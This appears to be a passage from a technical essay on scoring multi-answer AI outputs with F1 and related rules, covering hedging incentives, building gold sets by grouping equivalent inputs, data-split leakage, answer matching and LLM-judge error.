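The systems in the paper are now old. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed six scores reported by developers in June 2026, including 0.931 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.830 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Progress is hard to judge because the 0.931 could be an F1 or a fully correct share. It would be 11 points above the Gemini agent's F1, or 27 points above its fully correct share. Early news reports had the same ambiguity. Analytics India Magazine's *Google's New Deep Research Agent Scores SoTA Results on Benchmarks* gave the agent's score as 66.1%, which is its fully correct share, although the paper ranks systems by F1.

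OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, counts a reply as correct only if it has every expected answer and no extras (*DeepSearchQA search results on OpenRouter*, 2026). Its best result, from August 2026, is 77.0% for Claude Opus 5 on 745 of the questions. This probably understates what the model can do with full web access, because it could read only excerpts from search results, not whole pages. Both sets of scores predate the models that the leading laboratories released in autumn 2026.

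In these runs, Claude Opus 5 also scored higher when it had more turns to search. With the same search provider, it got 34.8% when limited to one turn, 58.0% with five and 77.0% with 25. In one run, a system was asked which universities appeared in three rankings and named only Harvard and Yale. It missed three of the five correct answers and never searched for one of the rankings. The reply failed OpenRouter's test, but it would have an F1 of 0.57.

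### Lists that are too short

Models often have high precision and low recall on multi-answer questions about genes. In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) built more than 540,000 questions from biological databases and tested 27 models, none newer than the GPT-5 generation, on a sample. Questions about a gene's synonyms, its related proteins and where it is expressed have several correct options each. On these three tasks, precision was almost always higher than recall.

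Huang and colleagues conclude that the models give the answers they are most confident about and leave out others, but the scores don't establish why the others are missing. Precision and recall have the same numerator, so on a question with at least one match, precision is higher than recall exactly when the reply contains fewer answers than the gold set. A model could give a short reply because it leaves out answers it rates as likely or because it can't identify the others.

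The half-of-F1 rule suggests that one could tell these apart by asking a model for the probability that each option is correct and checking whether it left out any above half its F1. A model with an F1 of 0.55 should select every option with a probability above about 28%. If it selects only options it rates above 50%, its lists will be too short for the best F1, even if its probabilities are accurate.

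This habit shows up in F1 to some extent. Across the models, F1 had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.97 with recall on the three tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.86 with precision. The differences in F1 between models therefore mostly reflected how much of the gold set each model found.

### Changing what the score rewards

The smallest change to F1 is to use F-beta instead. The same derivation gives a threshold of F-beta/(1 + β²) for adding another answer. At a score of 0.8, the threshold is 64% for β = 1/2, 40% for F1 and 16% for β = 2. A lower β discourages guessing, but the threshold still falls when the rest of the reply is poor.

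With a stated penalty for wrong answers, the decision to add an answer no longer depends on the rest of the reply. If each match earns one point and each wrong answer loses c points, an answer is worth adding when its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. The penalty can reflect how people will use the list. It should be small for a researcher who can dismiss a wrong suggestion in seconds, but large if a program will act on every item. Scores can go below zero, and the scorer shouldn't round them up to zero, because further wrong answers would then no longer lower the score.

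The rules differ on the question with candidates at 60% and 40%:

| Scoring rule | Average for naming the likelier answer | Score for naming both |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| F-beta, β = 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Jaccard index | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Matches minus wrong answers (c = 1) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Exact set match | 0.60 | 0 |

Reporting precision and recall separately makes hedging visible, though it doesn't remove the incentive to hedge. A system that always names the likelier candidate has a precision and recall of 0.60, while one that always names both candidates has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.

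Strict categories like those of DeepSearchQA show how often each kind of failure occurs, which average scores can't show. But the partially correct category combines replies that only omit correct answers with replies that also include wrong ones, and splitting it in two would make it more useful. For questions known to have one answer, exact match is the simplest remedy, and a benchmark can keep F1 for the rest.

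A system can adapt to a scoring rule only if it has information about the rule. EvalScope doesn't tell the model whether a DeepSearchQA prompt has one answer or several, so the model has to infer this from the wording. The only correct answer to "Which US states border Maine?" is New Hampshire, though the wording suggests a list. One of the paper's examples of a wrong reply adds Vermont. If a benchmark is meant to measure judgement about when to stop adding answers, its instructions should at least state how much a wrong answer lowers the score compared with a missing one.

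## Building the gold set by grouping equivalent inputs

Computing F1 requires a gold set, which many datasets lack. They record what somebody did on one occasion, such as the reply a clerk gave a customer, the ingredients a chemist used or the next step a mathematician took in a proof. Each record has a single output, even if others would have been just as good. But if the same input occurs in several records with different outputs, a researcher can combine those outputs into a gold set.

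In retrosynthesis, a system receives a target molecule and proposes a set of precursors, the substances that react to form it. Often many sets would work. *Predicting retrosynthetic pathways using a combined linguistic model and hyper-graph exploration strategy* (2019) concluded that comparing a proposal with the one recorded set is an inadequate test, because it mainly rewards a model for retrieving the expected answer from the data. *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage* (2026) still counts a proposal as correct only if it matches the whole recorded set. A model gets no credit for a different set, even one that another chemist has used for the same molecule.

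### From records to input groups

An *input group* is a set of inputs treated as equivalent, so that an output correct for one counts as correct for all. Building gold sets from input groups takes five steps:

1. Decide when two inputs are equivalent.
2. Reduce each input to a *canonical form*, a standard version that all equivalent inputs share.
3. Put all records with the same canonical form in one group.
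4. Take the union of their recorded outputs as the gold set.
5. Score each proposed set against that gold set.

In symbols, let the records be (x₁, Y₁), (x₂, Y₂) and so on, where each x is an input and each Y is the set of outputs recorded for it. Write c(x) for the canonical form of x. The gold set for a canonical form k is

G(k) = the union of all Yᵢ for which c(xᵢ) = k

An equivalence relation has to meet three conditions. Every input is equivalent to itself. If x is equivalent to y, then y is equivalent to x. And if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is equivalent to z. The relation "has the same canonical form as" always meets all three, but the groups are right only if every output that is correct for one member is correct for the others. Whether this holds depends on the subject matter.

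Molecules have a well-established canonical form. Chemists write them as strings in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol can be "CCO" or "OCC", and standard software converts both to the same string. *ConRetroBert* (2026) does this for every molecule in a set of reactants, sorts the strings and joins them with full stops, so that each set has exactly one key. It uses the keys to compare outputs, but a researcher could use the same conversion to group reactions by their product.

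Grouping equivalent inputs takes a little more work for mathematical proofs. In Lean, a program that checks proofs, the user works from a *proof state*, which lists the available hypotheses and the goal still to prove. Users name the hypotheses, so one state may contain "h: x > 0" and another "hx: x > 0". *LEAN-GitHub* (2024) renames hypotheses by the order in which Lean stores them, so states that differ only in those names become identical. Two states with the same hypotheses in a different order would still look different.

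### A worked example

Suppose three records have equivalent inputs and their outputs are {A}, {B} and {A, C}. A system proposes {A, B}. Its F1 is 2/3 against {A}, 2/3 against {B} and 1/2 against {A, C}, for an average of 0.61. If the gold set is the union of the outputs, {A, B, C}, the system has two matches and an F1 of 0.80.

Now suppose a fourth record, with the output D, ends up in the group by mistake. The gold set becomes {A, B, C, D}. The table compares four replies:

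| Proposed set | Mean F1 over the three separate records | F1 against {A, B, C} | F1 after the wrong merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| {A, B} | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| {A, B, D} | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

When the scorer treats the records separately, the complete answer {A, B, C} scores slightly lower than {A, B}, and no reply can score above 0.61 because the records list different answers. Grouping records with equivalent inputs fixes both problems.

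The wrong merge lowers the score of {A, B} from 0.80 to 0.67. It also rewards a system for proposing D, raising the score of {A, B, D} from 0.67 to 0.86, the same as the complete answer. On the fourth input, a system that correctly answers D alone gets only 0.40, because the gold set now includes three answers that are wrong for that input.

Groups can also be too narrow. If the third input is equivalent to the other two but gets a different canonical form, there are two gold sets, {A, B} and {A, C}. The complete answer {A, B, C} then scores 0.80 on both, because C counts as wrong in one group and B in the other. The incomplete answer {A, B} scores 1.00 on the first gold set and 0.50 on the second.

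### Facts grouped by subject and relation

Knowledge bases make grouping easy because they store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Lionel Messi, "played for" and FC Barcelona. The subject and relation together form the key, and the objects that share a key form the gold set.

El Hamdani and colleagues built their 19,137 questions this way from YAGO, a cleaned-up subset of the knowledge base Wikidata. They sampled up to 400 subjects for each relation and turned each subject-relation pair into a question, such as which teams Messi has played for. The gold sets contain 38,374 answers, an average of 2.0 per question. Two thirds of the questions (12,898) have one answer, and the other 6,239 average about four. On KAMEL, an older set of 12,200 questions that they also used, only 10% of questions have more than one answer.

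These sizes limit the recall of a system that gives one answer per question. Its recall on a question can't exceed 1/g, where g is the size of the gold set. Even if it were right every time, its pooled recall over the YAGO questions would be 19,137/38,374, or 50%. Its mean recall per question would be much higher, between 75% and 84%, because most questions have only one answer. A system may therefore have low pooled recall only because it gives one answer at a time.

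The gold sets also depend on the accuracy of the underlying facts. El Hamdani and colleagues chose YAGO because they had found errors in Wikidata, such as a fellowship recorded as an award. YAGO's consistency rules remove about 28% of Wikidata's facts. Without such a filter, wrong facts would enter the gold sets, and a system that correctly left them out would lose recall.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, had an F1 of 32.3% on these questions when it wrote its answers freely. With the same gold sets, its F1 rose to 46.0% when the researchers restricted its output to names that the knowledge base lists for the relation. The gain comes partly from standardizing the wording of answers, which is a separate problem from grouping, and partly from the list ruling out many wrong answers.

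### Recipes grouped by material

In *Retrieval-Retro* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the inputs are inorganic materials, such as the compounds in batteries, and the outputs are sets of precursors. The canonical form is the material's composition, or the proportion of each chemical element in it. For silicon dioxide, that is one third silicon and two thirds oxygen. Grouping 33,343 recipes from 24,304 scientific papers produced 28,598 target materials.

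Most of these groups are small, with only one recorded precursor set for 26,944 materials (94%). The remaining 1,654 materials have 2.7 sets on average, and the largest gold set has 34. A material whose gold set has one member may have other working recipes that chemists haven't published.

Each member of these gold sets is itself a set of precursors. If a recipe needs three precursors and the system names only two, the proposal counts as wrong, because a chemist can't make the material from an incomplete list. The scorer never mixes precursors from different recipes.

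The recall figures that Noh and colleagues report are also F1 scores. Their system proposes exactly as many precursor sets as are recorded for each material. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore equal, because the numbers of proposed and gold answers are the same. On a random split of the data, the system scored 74.6% averaged over materials and 75.5% pooled. The two scores are close because few materials have several recorded sets.

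This makes the task easier because the system doesn't have to decide how many recipes to propose. But all of the system's proposals for a material contain the same number of precursors, which makes the task harder because it can't recover both a recipe with two precursors and one with three.

### Proof states and the theorems that help

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Effective Premise Retrieval Model for Efficient Mathematical Formalization*, trained a search engine for Lean that takes a proof state and suggests *premises*, existing theorems that may help with the proof. The gold sets come from Mathlib, a large library of proofs written by people. For each distinct proof state, the gold set contains the premises that the recorded proof steps used.

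Their results show how the length of the list affects the scores:

| Premises suggested | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8% | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 14.9% | 38.2% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 46.5% | 15.5% |

The F1 column uses mean precision and mean recall. With one suggestion, recall is 57% of precision, so when that suggestion was right, it covered 57% of the gold set on average, and the system had no way to get the rest. With ten suggestions, the limit is on precision. If the gold set has two members, a list of ten can't have a precision above 20% or an F1 above 1/3.

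Tao and colleagues count a premise as relevant both to the state before a step and to the state after it. A state in the middle of a proof therefore has relevant premises from both the step that led to it and the step that follows. This is reasonable for training a model to recognise related theorems. But a user who wants to know what to do next has no use for the theorem that produced the current state, and a gold set built this way would still count that theorem as correct.

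Taking the union of premises also loses information about which ones belong together. Suppose one proof continues from a state by using theorems 1 and 2 together, and another uses theorem 3 alone. The union has three members, so a system that suggests only theorem 3 gets an F1 of 0.50. A system that suggests only theorem 1 gets the same score, even though theorem 1 alone is not enough to continue the proof. Treating each combination as one output, as Noh and colleagues do with precursors, avoids this problem.

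### Conversations in the same state

Conversations rarely match word for word, so grouping them requires summarizing what matters in each. *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context* (Zhang, Ou and Yu, 2019) does this for MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations between tourists and information clerks. It reduces each point in a conversation to a state with four parts: the topic, the tourist's requirements so far, the result of the database search and what the tourist has just done. It reduces the clerk's replies to actions, such as "recommend a hotel" or "ask for the area".

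In one example, the tourist wants a moderately priced four-star hotel with free wifi and parking, and nine hotels match. Many clerks would ask about the area to narrow the list. The clerk in this conversation recommended a guest house and offered to book it. Both responses are sensible, but the record contains only the recommendation. Zhang and colleagues collect the actions from every training conversation that reached the same state and treat all of them as valid.

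They used these sets to train a model, not to compute F1, but the results are evidence about the quality of the groups. Three judges rated five responses from each model at 100 points in the conversations. Training on the grouped actions raised the share of good responses from 56.5% to 63.0% and made responses more varied, but it also raised the share of invalid responses from 6.1% to 9.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels for states and actions may have put invalid actions into some of the sets. A scorer that used these sets as gold sets would reward any invalid actions in them.

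### Similar inputs may not be equivalent

Grouping inputs whose similarity exceeds some threshold can put very different inputs in the same group, because similarity isn't transitive. Suppose three people search for a hotel with budgets of £50, £60 and £70, and the scorer merges budgets that are within £10 of each other. All three searches end up in one group, because the £60 search is close enough to both of the others. A £70 room then counts as correct for someone who can pay only £50. With enough searches in between, the group could also include a budget of £500.

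One remedy is to require every pair in a group to pass the test, not just neighbouring pairs. The £60 search could then join either of the others, but not both, so the result depends on the order of merging. Fixed price bands give a unique answer, although they separate £59 from £60. Whichever rule the researcher picks, comparing the least similar members of the largest groups is a useful check.

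Sometimes the correct outputs for one input are also correct for another, but not the reverse. A £50 room suits someone with a budget of £70, but a £70 room doesn't suit someone with a budget of £50. A Lean theorem that proves a goal from two hypotheses still works if a third is available, but a theorem that needs the third may fail without it. Grouping these inputs doesn't work because all members of a group share one gold set. The researcher can instead build a separate gold set for each input, and add outputs only from records whose conditions are at least as strict as that input's.

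Tests of AI agents that operate phones constantly have to match screens that differ slightly, because adverts and recommendations change between visits to the same page. *MobiFlow* (2026), a test with 240 tasks in 20 apps, merges recordings of people or agents doing the same task. An algorithm labels each screen, merges screens with equal labels and allows every action recorded at that point. Seven recordings covered all the valid ways to post a comment on the social network Weibo, a task of about 15 steps. *ElderBench* (2026), a test built around older users, also merges equivalent screens and accepts any action recorded from the merged screen. Both mainly measure whether agents complete tasks, but the actions allowed at each screen are a gold set for that screen.

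The hard cases are screens that look alike but call for different actions. A shopping page hardly changes after the user taps "Add to Cart", yet tapping it again would be a mistake. *ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses similarity only to find candidates for merging. A language model describes each screenshot, and a second model checks whether an action such as adding to the cart separates pairs with similar descriptions. People then correct the remaining errors. This is slower than using a similarity threshold alone, but it tests whether the same actions are right on both screens.

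### How much context to keep

If the canonical form leaves out something that affects the answer, the gold set will contain outputs that are wrong for some inputs in the group. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the president of France?" was Nicolas Sarkozy in 2010 and Emmanuel Macron in 2020. If the canonical form omits the date, both names will count as correct for either year.

The datasets above have less obvious gaps of this kind. Quartz and silica glass are both silicon dioxide, so grouping by composition treats them as one target even though manufacturers make them differently. Noh and colleagues also acknowledge that temperature, time and pressure affect the result of a synthesis, but their model leaves these out. In the conversation data, the state doesn't include what the clerk has already said, so "Recommend a hotel" may be helpful in one conversation and a repetition in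 another with the same state. On a phone, a user who has to message two people sees the same contact list before and after the first message. If the group ignores which messages the user has sent, finishing the task could count as a valid action before both messages are sent.

Keeping every detail would be no better, because hardly any two inputs would then match. For example, two Lean proof states may share one goal but differ in the others. *LeanTree* (2025) splits such states into individual goals, so that different routes through a proof can arrive at the same goal. The splitting was meant to speed up proof search, but it would also let a researcher find more records for each goal. It is safe only if the goals are independent. If two goals share a value that the user still has to choose, a step that solves one may make the other impossible.

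Adding context can also express what the user wants. *Lean Finder* (2025) notes that a proof state often allows several plausible next directions, and it lets users describe the one they intend to take. For training, it pairs the current state with the state that follows. Using this pair as the key would put theorems for different directions in different groups, so each gold set would be smaller and closer to the user's request.

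A practical test for each piece of context is whether changing it could change which outputs are correct. For example, changing the date of a question can change its correct answers, but renaming a hypothesis can't.

### One error affects the whole group

After grouping, a wrong output affects the score for every record in the group, not just the record that contains it. Larger groups are also more likely to contain an error. If 2% of records have a wrong output and the errors are independent, a group of three records has a 6% chance of containing an error, and a group of 34 has a 50% chance.

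A researcher could accept only outputs that occur in at least two records. This removes most isolated errors, but it also removes correct answers that few people chose. In the worked example, only A occurs twice, so the gold set would shrink from {A, B, C} to {A} and the system's F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. The rule makes sense only when groups have many records. For smaller groups, it is better to have an expert check the outputs that occur once, starting with the largest of these groups, where a mistake affects the most records.

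Labeling errors can also make gold sets too small. Zhang and colleagues found that incorrect labels in MultiWOZ left many conversation states with only one valid action. If a state is mislabeled, its record goes into the wrong group, so one gold set gains an invalid action and another may lose a valid one.

### Counting groups or counting records

After grouping, the researcher has to decide whether to average scores over groups or over records. This choice can change which system scores higher. In the worked example with groups that are too narrow, the gold sets are {A, B}, from two records, and {A, C}, from one. The reply {A, B} has an F1 of 1 on the first and 0.50 on the second, while {A, B, C} has 0.80 on both. {A, B, C} therefore scores higher when we average over groups (0.80 to 0.75), but {A, B} scores higher when we average over records (0.83 to 0.80).

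Counting records suits a system whose users will send each input about as often as it occurs in the data. Counting groups is better for testing how many different inputs the system can handle, and it keeps a few very common inputs, such as the opening of a hotel enquiry, from dominating the score.

The number of records also affects the gold set. An input that occurs fifty times will usually have more distinct recorded outputs than one that occurs once, even if both have the same number of correct answers. A system that always gives two good answers will tend to have lower recall on the common input and lower precision on the rare one. Reporting the scores separately for small and large groups shows how much this affects the result.

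### Splitting the data by group

Developers usually train a system on one part of the data and test it on another. If they assign records at random, members of the same group can end up in both parts. If 80% of records go to training and a test record belongs to a group of three, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data.

Suppose the records with {A} and {A, C} are in the training data and the record with {B} is in the test data. A program that only looks up the training outputs for an equivalent input returns {A, C}. Its F1 against the full gold set {A, B, C} is 0.80, the same as for a system that worked out A and B without having seen the input. Building the gold set from the test records alone doesn't help, because the gold set would be {B} and A would count as wrong even though the training data shows it is correct.

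Researchers can keep equivalent inputs from appearing in both the training and test data by forming the groups first and then assigning each whole group to one or the other. Splitting by a larger unit, such as the theorem or the conversation, isn't always enough, because the same proof state can occur in the proofs of two theorems. Splitting by date can also divide a group, if it has both old and new records. Researchers then have to drop the old records from training or leave the input out of the test.

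Outputs can overlap even when inputs don't. Tao and colleagues compared a random split with one in which no premise from the test data appears in training. The table shows recall with five suggestions for their own model, an earlier Lean search model called ReProver and two general-purpose models that they fine-tuned:

| Model | Random split | Test premises absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues' model | 38.2% | 23.4% |
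| ReProver | 28.8% | 14.3% |
| UniXcoder | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| E5-large-v2 | 19.0% | 18.2% |

ReProver is well ahead of the two general-purpose models on the random split but behind both on the stricter one. Much of its advantage seems to come from having seen the right premises in training. That isn't necessarily cheating, since people who write proofs also reuse familiar theorems, but the random split is a poor test of how well a model will handle new ones.

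Noh and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained their system on papers published up to 2014 and tested it on papers from 2017 to 2020. Its average recall fell from 74.6% to 61.0%. In the later papers, its first proposal was right for 66.0% of the materials that shared precursors with the training data, but for 20.2% of those with entirely new precursors.

Splitting the data controls only the training that a developer adds to a language model. The model's earlier training data may include public sources such as Mathlib or Wikidata, so a researcher who wants to test it on unseen inputs needs records from after that data ends.

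## Deciding whether a proposed answer matches a recorded one

Precision, recall and F1 all depend on how many answers the proposed set and the gold set share. For free text, both that number and the size of the proposed set depend on whether the scorer counts wordings such as "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots", two names for one American football team, as the same answer. The scorer therefore has to choose a matching rule before calculating F1.

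### From a reply to a count of matches

Scoring a written reply takes six steps:

1. Split the reply into items.
2. Normalise each item, for example by removing capitals, punctuation and articles.
3. Merge items that are variant wordings of one answer.
4. Align the remaining items with the gold answers they might match.
5. Judge whether each aligned pair really is the same answer.
6. Count the matches, the proposed answers and the gold answers.

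Splitting a response into answers and cleaning up the text can cause errors before any answers are compared. A program that splits lists at "and" turns "Trinidad and Tobago" into two wrong answers, and one that deletes punctuation makes the names of the programming languages C and C++ identical.

The later steps matter more. Suppose the question is which NFL teams Tom Brady played for, and the gold set is New England Patriots and Tampa Bay Buccaneers. A reply lists "New England Patriots", "NE Patriots" and "Jacksonville Jaguars". It has one team right, one wrong and one missing, but its F1 can be anything from 0.40 to 0.80:

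| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| Many-to-one, every matching item earns credit | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| Many-to-one, recall counts each gold answer once | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.57 |
| One-to-one, duplicates kept | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| One-to-one, duplicates merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

Many-to-one matching lets several proposed items match the same gold answer. In the second row, two wordings of "Patriots" both count as correct, so recall is perfect although the Buccaneers are missing. A third wording would raise recall to 3/2. Counting each gold answer once fixes recall, but repetition still raises precision. A reply with nine wordings of "Patriots" and one wrong team would have a precision of 9/10.

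One-to-one matching pairs each gold answer with at most one proposed answer. This prevents double credit, but the second wording then lowers the score as much as a wrong team would. Merging duplicates first gives 0.50 under both one-to-one and many-to-one matching. This is the correct score under the definition, because the reply has two distinct answers.

Exact string matching gives the same result as one-to-one matching here only because the reply happens to include the recorded wording. If the reply had used different wording, it would have found no match.

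A simple way to merge duplicates is to combine proposed items that match the same gold answer. But this still counts "Jacksonville Jaguars" and "the Jags" as two wrong answers, because neither matches a gold answer. To merge those as well, the scorer has to compare the proposed items with each other, which takes 45 comparisons for a list of ten.

### When repetition counts

Sometimes a repeated answer is part of the correct reply. If the question asks for the winner of each men's football World Cup from 1994 to 2002, the answer is Brazil, France and Brazil, and merging would lose one of them. A collection that allows repeats is called a multiset. Welleck, Yao and colleagues (2017), in *Loss Functions for Multiset Prediction*, define the scores for such collections, with the objects in a photograph as one use. Write a(c) for the number of times answer c occurs in the reply and b(c) for the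 number of times it occurs in the gold multiset. Then

precision = 1 − (sum over c of max(a(c) − b(c), 0)) / p

recall = 1 − (sum over c of max(b(c) − a(c), 0)) / g

where p and g now count repeats. The same scores come from setting the number of matches m to the sum of the smaller of a(c) and b(c), so F1 is still 2m/(p + g). In an example from Welleck and colleagues, the reply is {a, a, b} and the gold multiset is {a, b}. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. If a photograph shows two cats and a dog and the system reports one cat and two dogs, precision and recall are both 2/3, while ordinary sets would give full marks.

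For the World Cup question, multisets are still too lenient. "France, Brazil, Brazil" gets full marks even if the system assigned France to 1994. It is better to make each item a year paired with its winner, such as "1994, Brazil". No item then repeats, so ordinary sets are enough.

### What string comparison misses

In *Answer Consolidation*, Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2022) proposed testing whether two answers are equivalent by turning each into a yes-or-no question and checking whether the other answers it. "Coffee can make you slim down" and "Coffee can help with weight loss" pass because each implies a yes to the other's question. "Coffee can relieve headache" is irrelevant to both questions.

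The researchers asked crowd workers to group web sentences that gave the same answer, then examined 100 of the pairs. In 56% of them, the answer phrases were the same apart from details such as capitals and punctuation, so a string comparison would work if a program had first extracted the right phrases. Another 11% differed in articles, verb tenses or synonyms. In 30%, recognising the match required understanding a paraphrase, and in the last 3% the researchers disagreed with the workers. The real share of hard cases is probably higher, because the dataset keeps only sentences on which all three workers agreed. Before that filter, the workers agreed on about 85% of pairs, so no judge of equivalence can be expected to match people perfectly.

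Short names are also difficult to match. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three small language models. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. Even after normalisation, exact match found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. An LLM judge found nearly all of them, and 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct.

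Exact match would probably miss fewer correct answers in ordinary use. The spouse questions average about 250 answers each, so repeated answers seem to count only once. If so, the recorded wording, which may be the most common, has no more weight than a wording that a model produced once in 1,000 tries.

One remedy is a list of accepted names for each answer. El Hamdani and colleagues map variants such as "PSG" and "Paris SG" to a standard name, the title of the Wikipedia article. They also show why approximate string matching is a poor substitute. The recorded answer for the owner of a Paris Metro station is "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". The wrong answer "Paris" has a higher string similarity to this than the correct answer "RATP Group" does.

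Checking answers against a list of names is easy and gives the same result every time. But it wrongly rejects any correct name missing from the list, and it can wrongly accept a name that two things share, such as "Giants", the name of both a football team and a baseball team. It also doesn't settle how specific an answer must be. El Hamdani and colleagues report that a model gave "marble" as the material of the Washington Square Arch when the recorded answer was "Tuckahoe marble". The yes-or-no test would treat these as different answers, because "marble" doesn't establish whether it is Tuckahoe marble. Whether the reply deserves credit depends on what the user needed to know.

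Mapping synonyms to one label goes further than listing names. *MER 2025* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which systems name the emotions in video clips without a fixed list to choose from. The scorer first reduces words to a base form, so "happier" and "happiness" become "happy". It then maps synonyms such as "joyful" to the same label. Next, it uses an emotion wheel, a diagram with basic emotions at the centre and finer ones further out, to replace each label with a broader one. Duplicates merge because they end up with the same label, and the scorer computes set precision and recall as usual.

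Broader labels hide more mistakes. If "annoyed" and "furious" both become "angry", a system that confuses them gets full credit. Lian and colleagues compute the F1 of the means for each mapping, then average the results over two levels of detail and five emotion wheels to reduce the influence of any one mapping.

### One-to-one matching with an LLM judge

No list of names or synonyms covers every wording, so several recent benchmarks use an LLM judge. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) combines an LLM judge with one-to-one matching. People wrote its 9,045 questions from 3,765 Wikipedia tables, and each answer is a list of three to ten items. Answers to the simple questions contain only names, such as the films that won a certain award. Answers to the complex questions also include details of each item, such as the recipient and result of each award nomination. A second person checked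 every question, and a later audit of 481 questions found errors in eight.

A program first extracts the numbered items from the reply. It then calculates the word overlap between each proposed item and each gold item, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" share one word and have five words in total, so their overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. An algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap, and the judge, an open model called GPT-OSS-120B, marks each pair correct or incorrect. Proposed items without a partner count as wrong. With five proposed and five gold items, this takes five calls to the judge instead of the 25 needed to check every combination.

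Giving the judge the whole list at once would be even simpler, but Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that the judge's decisions then agreed poorly with those of human graders. A judge given a whole list tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible.

A simpler rule, tested without the judge, accepts any pair of answers with an overlap above 0.5. If the recorded answer is "New England Patriots", this rule would reject "NE Patriots", which has an overlap of 0.4, and accept "New England Revolution", a soccer team, which has an overlap of 0.67. The rule agreed with human graders on 89.3% of items, while the judge agreed with them on 92.8%.

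Word overlap is less risky for alignment, because the judge still decides whether each pair matches, but it fails when the wordings have nothing in common. If the gold answers are "New York City" and "Los Angeles" and the reply is "LA" and "NYC", every overlap is zero, so the pairing is arbitrary and the judge may reject two correct answers. This was rare in practice. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 3,313 alignments by hand and found that 3,303 (99.7%) were right. Aligning items by a numerical measure of meaning instead changed the overall scores by less than 0.002. They attribute this to the answers being short names, dates and titles, so the result may not hold for answers written as sentences, where paraphrases are common.

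The published procedure doesn't merge duplicates. The Tom Brady reply would get 0.40, with "NE Patriots" counted as an error.

### What the ListQA scores measure

The models tested on ListQA, all from spring 2026 or earlier, answer its questions from memory. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 among those run without extended thinking, at 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with thinking at its low setting, reached 60.7%. When Claude Opus 4.6, without thinking, was also given the Wikipedia page behind each question, its F1 rose from 34.6% to 84.7%. The low scores therefore come mostly from missing knowledge and owe little to the matching rule.

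The rule has a large effect on the gap between simple and complex questions. With thinking off, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 43.0% on the simple questions and 22.4% on the complex ones. An item on a complex question is correct only if all the requested details are. If an item has three parts and a model gets each right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the whole item right only 51% of the time. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also report a looser recall that looks for each recorded name or detail separately, anywhere in the reply. On that measure, the same model scored 42.1% on the complex questions and 38.9% on the simple ones. The looser measure is too generous, since a detail such as "Won" can easily appear by chance, but the size of the gap clearly depends on what counts as one item.

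Formatting affects the score too. One reply listed three basketball teams with their years and records, and gave the tournament results in a sentence below the list. The results earned no credit because they were outside the list items.

For the 1,319 questions where order matters, a stricter score pairs items by position. Gemini 3.1 Pro with thinking scored 55.5% on these questions when order was ignored and 43.1% when it counted. Under this stricter score, leaving out one item can reduce the result to 0. If the gold list is A, B, C, D and the reply is B, C, D, every item is in the wrong position, even though the three items are in the right order.

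### How often the judge is wrong

To test the judge, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people grade 3,313 items from 571 replies by three models. F1 scores based on the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.965 with those based on the human verdicts. The judge-based scores were slightly lower for all three models. For Claude Opus 4.7, F1 was 0.346 with the judge and 0.374 with the human graders.

A judge's scores can correlate highly with human graders' scores even if many of its verdicts on individual items are wrong. The judge disagreed with the graders on 7.2% of items, and most items were wrong answers that are easy to reject. The study also reports a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.793. Combined with 92.8% agreement, this implies that the judge and the graders each accepted about 22% of the items. If the disagreements were split evenly, the judge rejected about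 16% of the correct answers and accepted about 5% of the wrong ones. It probably rejected slightly more of the correct answers than that, because its F1 scores were below the human ones.

The effect of such errors is easy to calculate. Suppose m correct pairs and w wrong pairs reach the judge, which rejects a share r of the correct pairs and accepts a share a of the wrong ones. The expected number of matches is then

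(1 − r) × m + a × w

Precision and recall both use this count, so false rejects lower both and false accepts raise both. The table shows the expected F1 of two replies. Each reply has ten items and the gold set has ten, so precision and recall are equal to F1.

| Judge | 8 items correct | 3 items correct |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Rejects 10% of correct pairs | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong pairs | 0.82 | 0.37 |
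| Makes both kinds of error | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Rejects 16%, accepts 5% (the estimate for ListQA) | 0.68 | 0.29 |

False rejects mainly lower the scores of good replies, and false accepts mainly raise those of bad ones, so either kind of error makes systems look more alike. In the last two rows, the gap between the replies shrinks from 0.50 to about 0.40.

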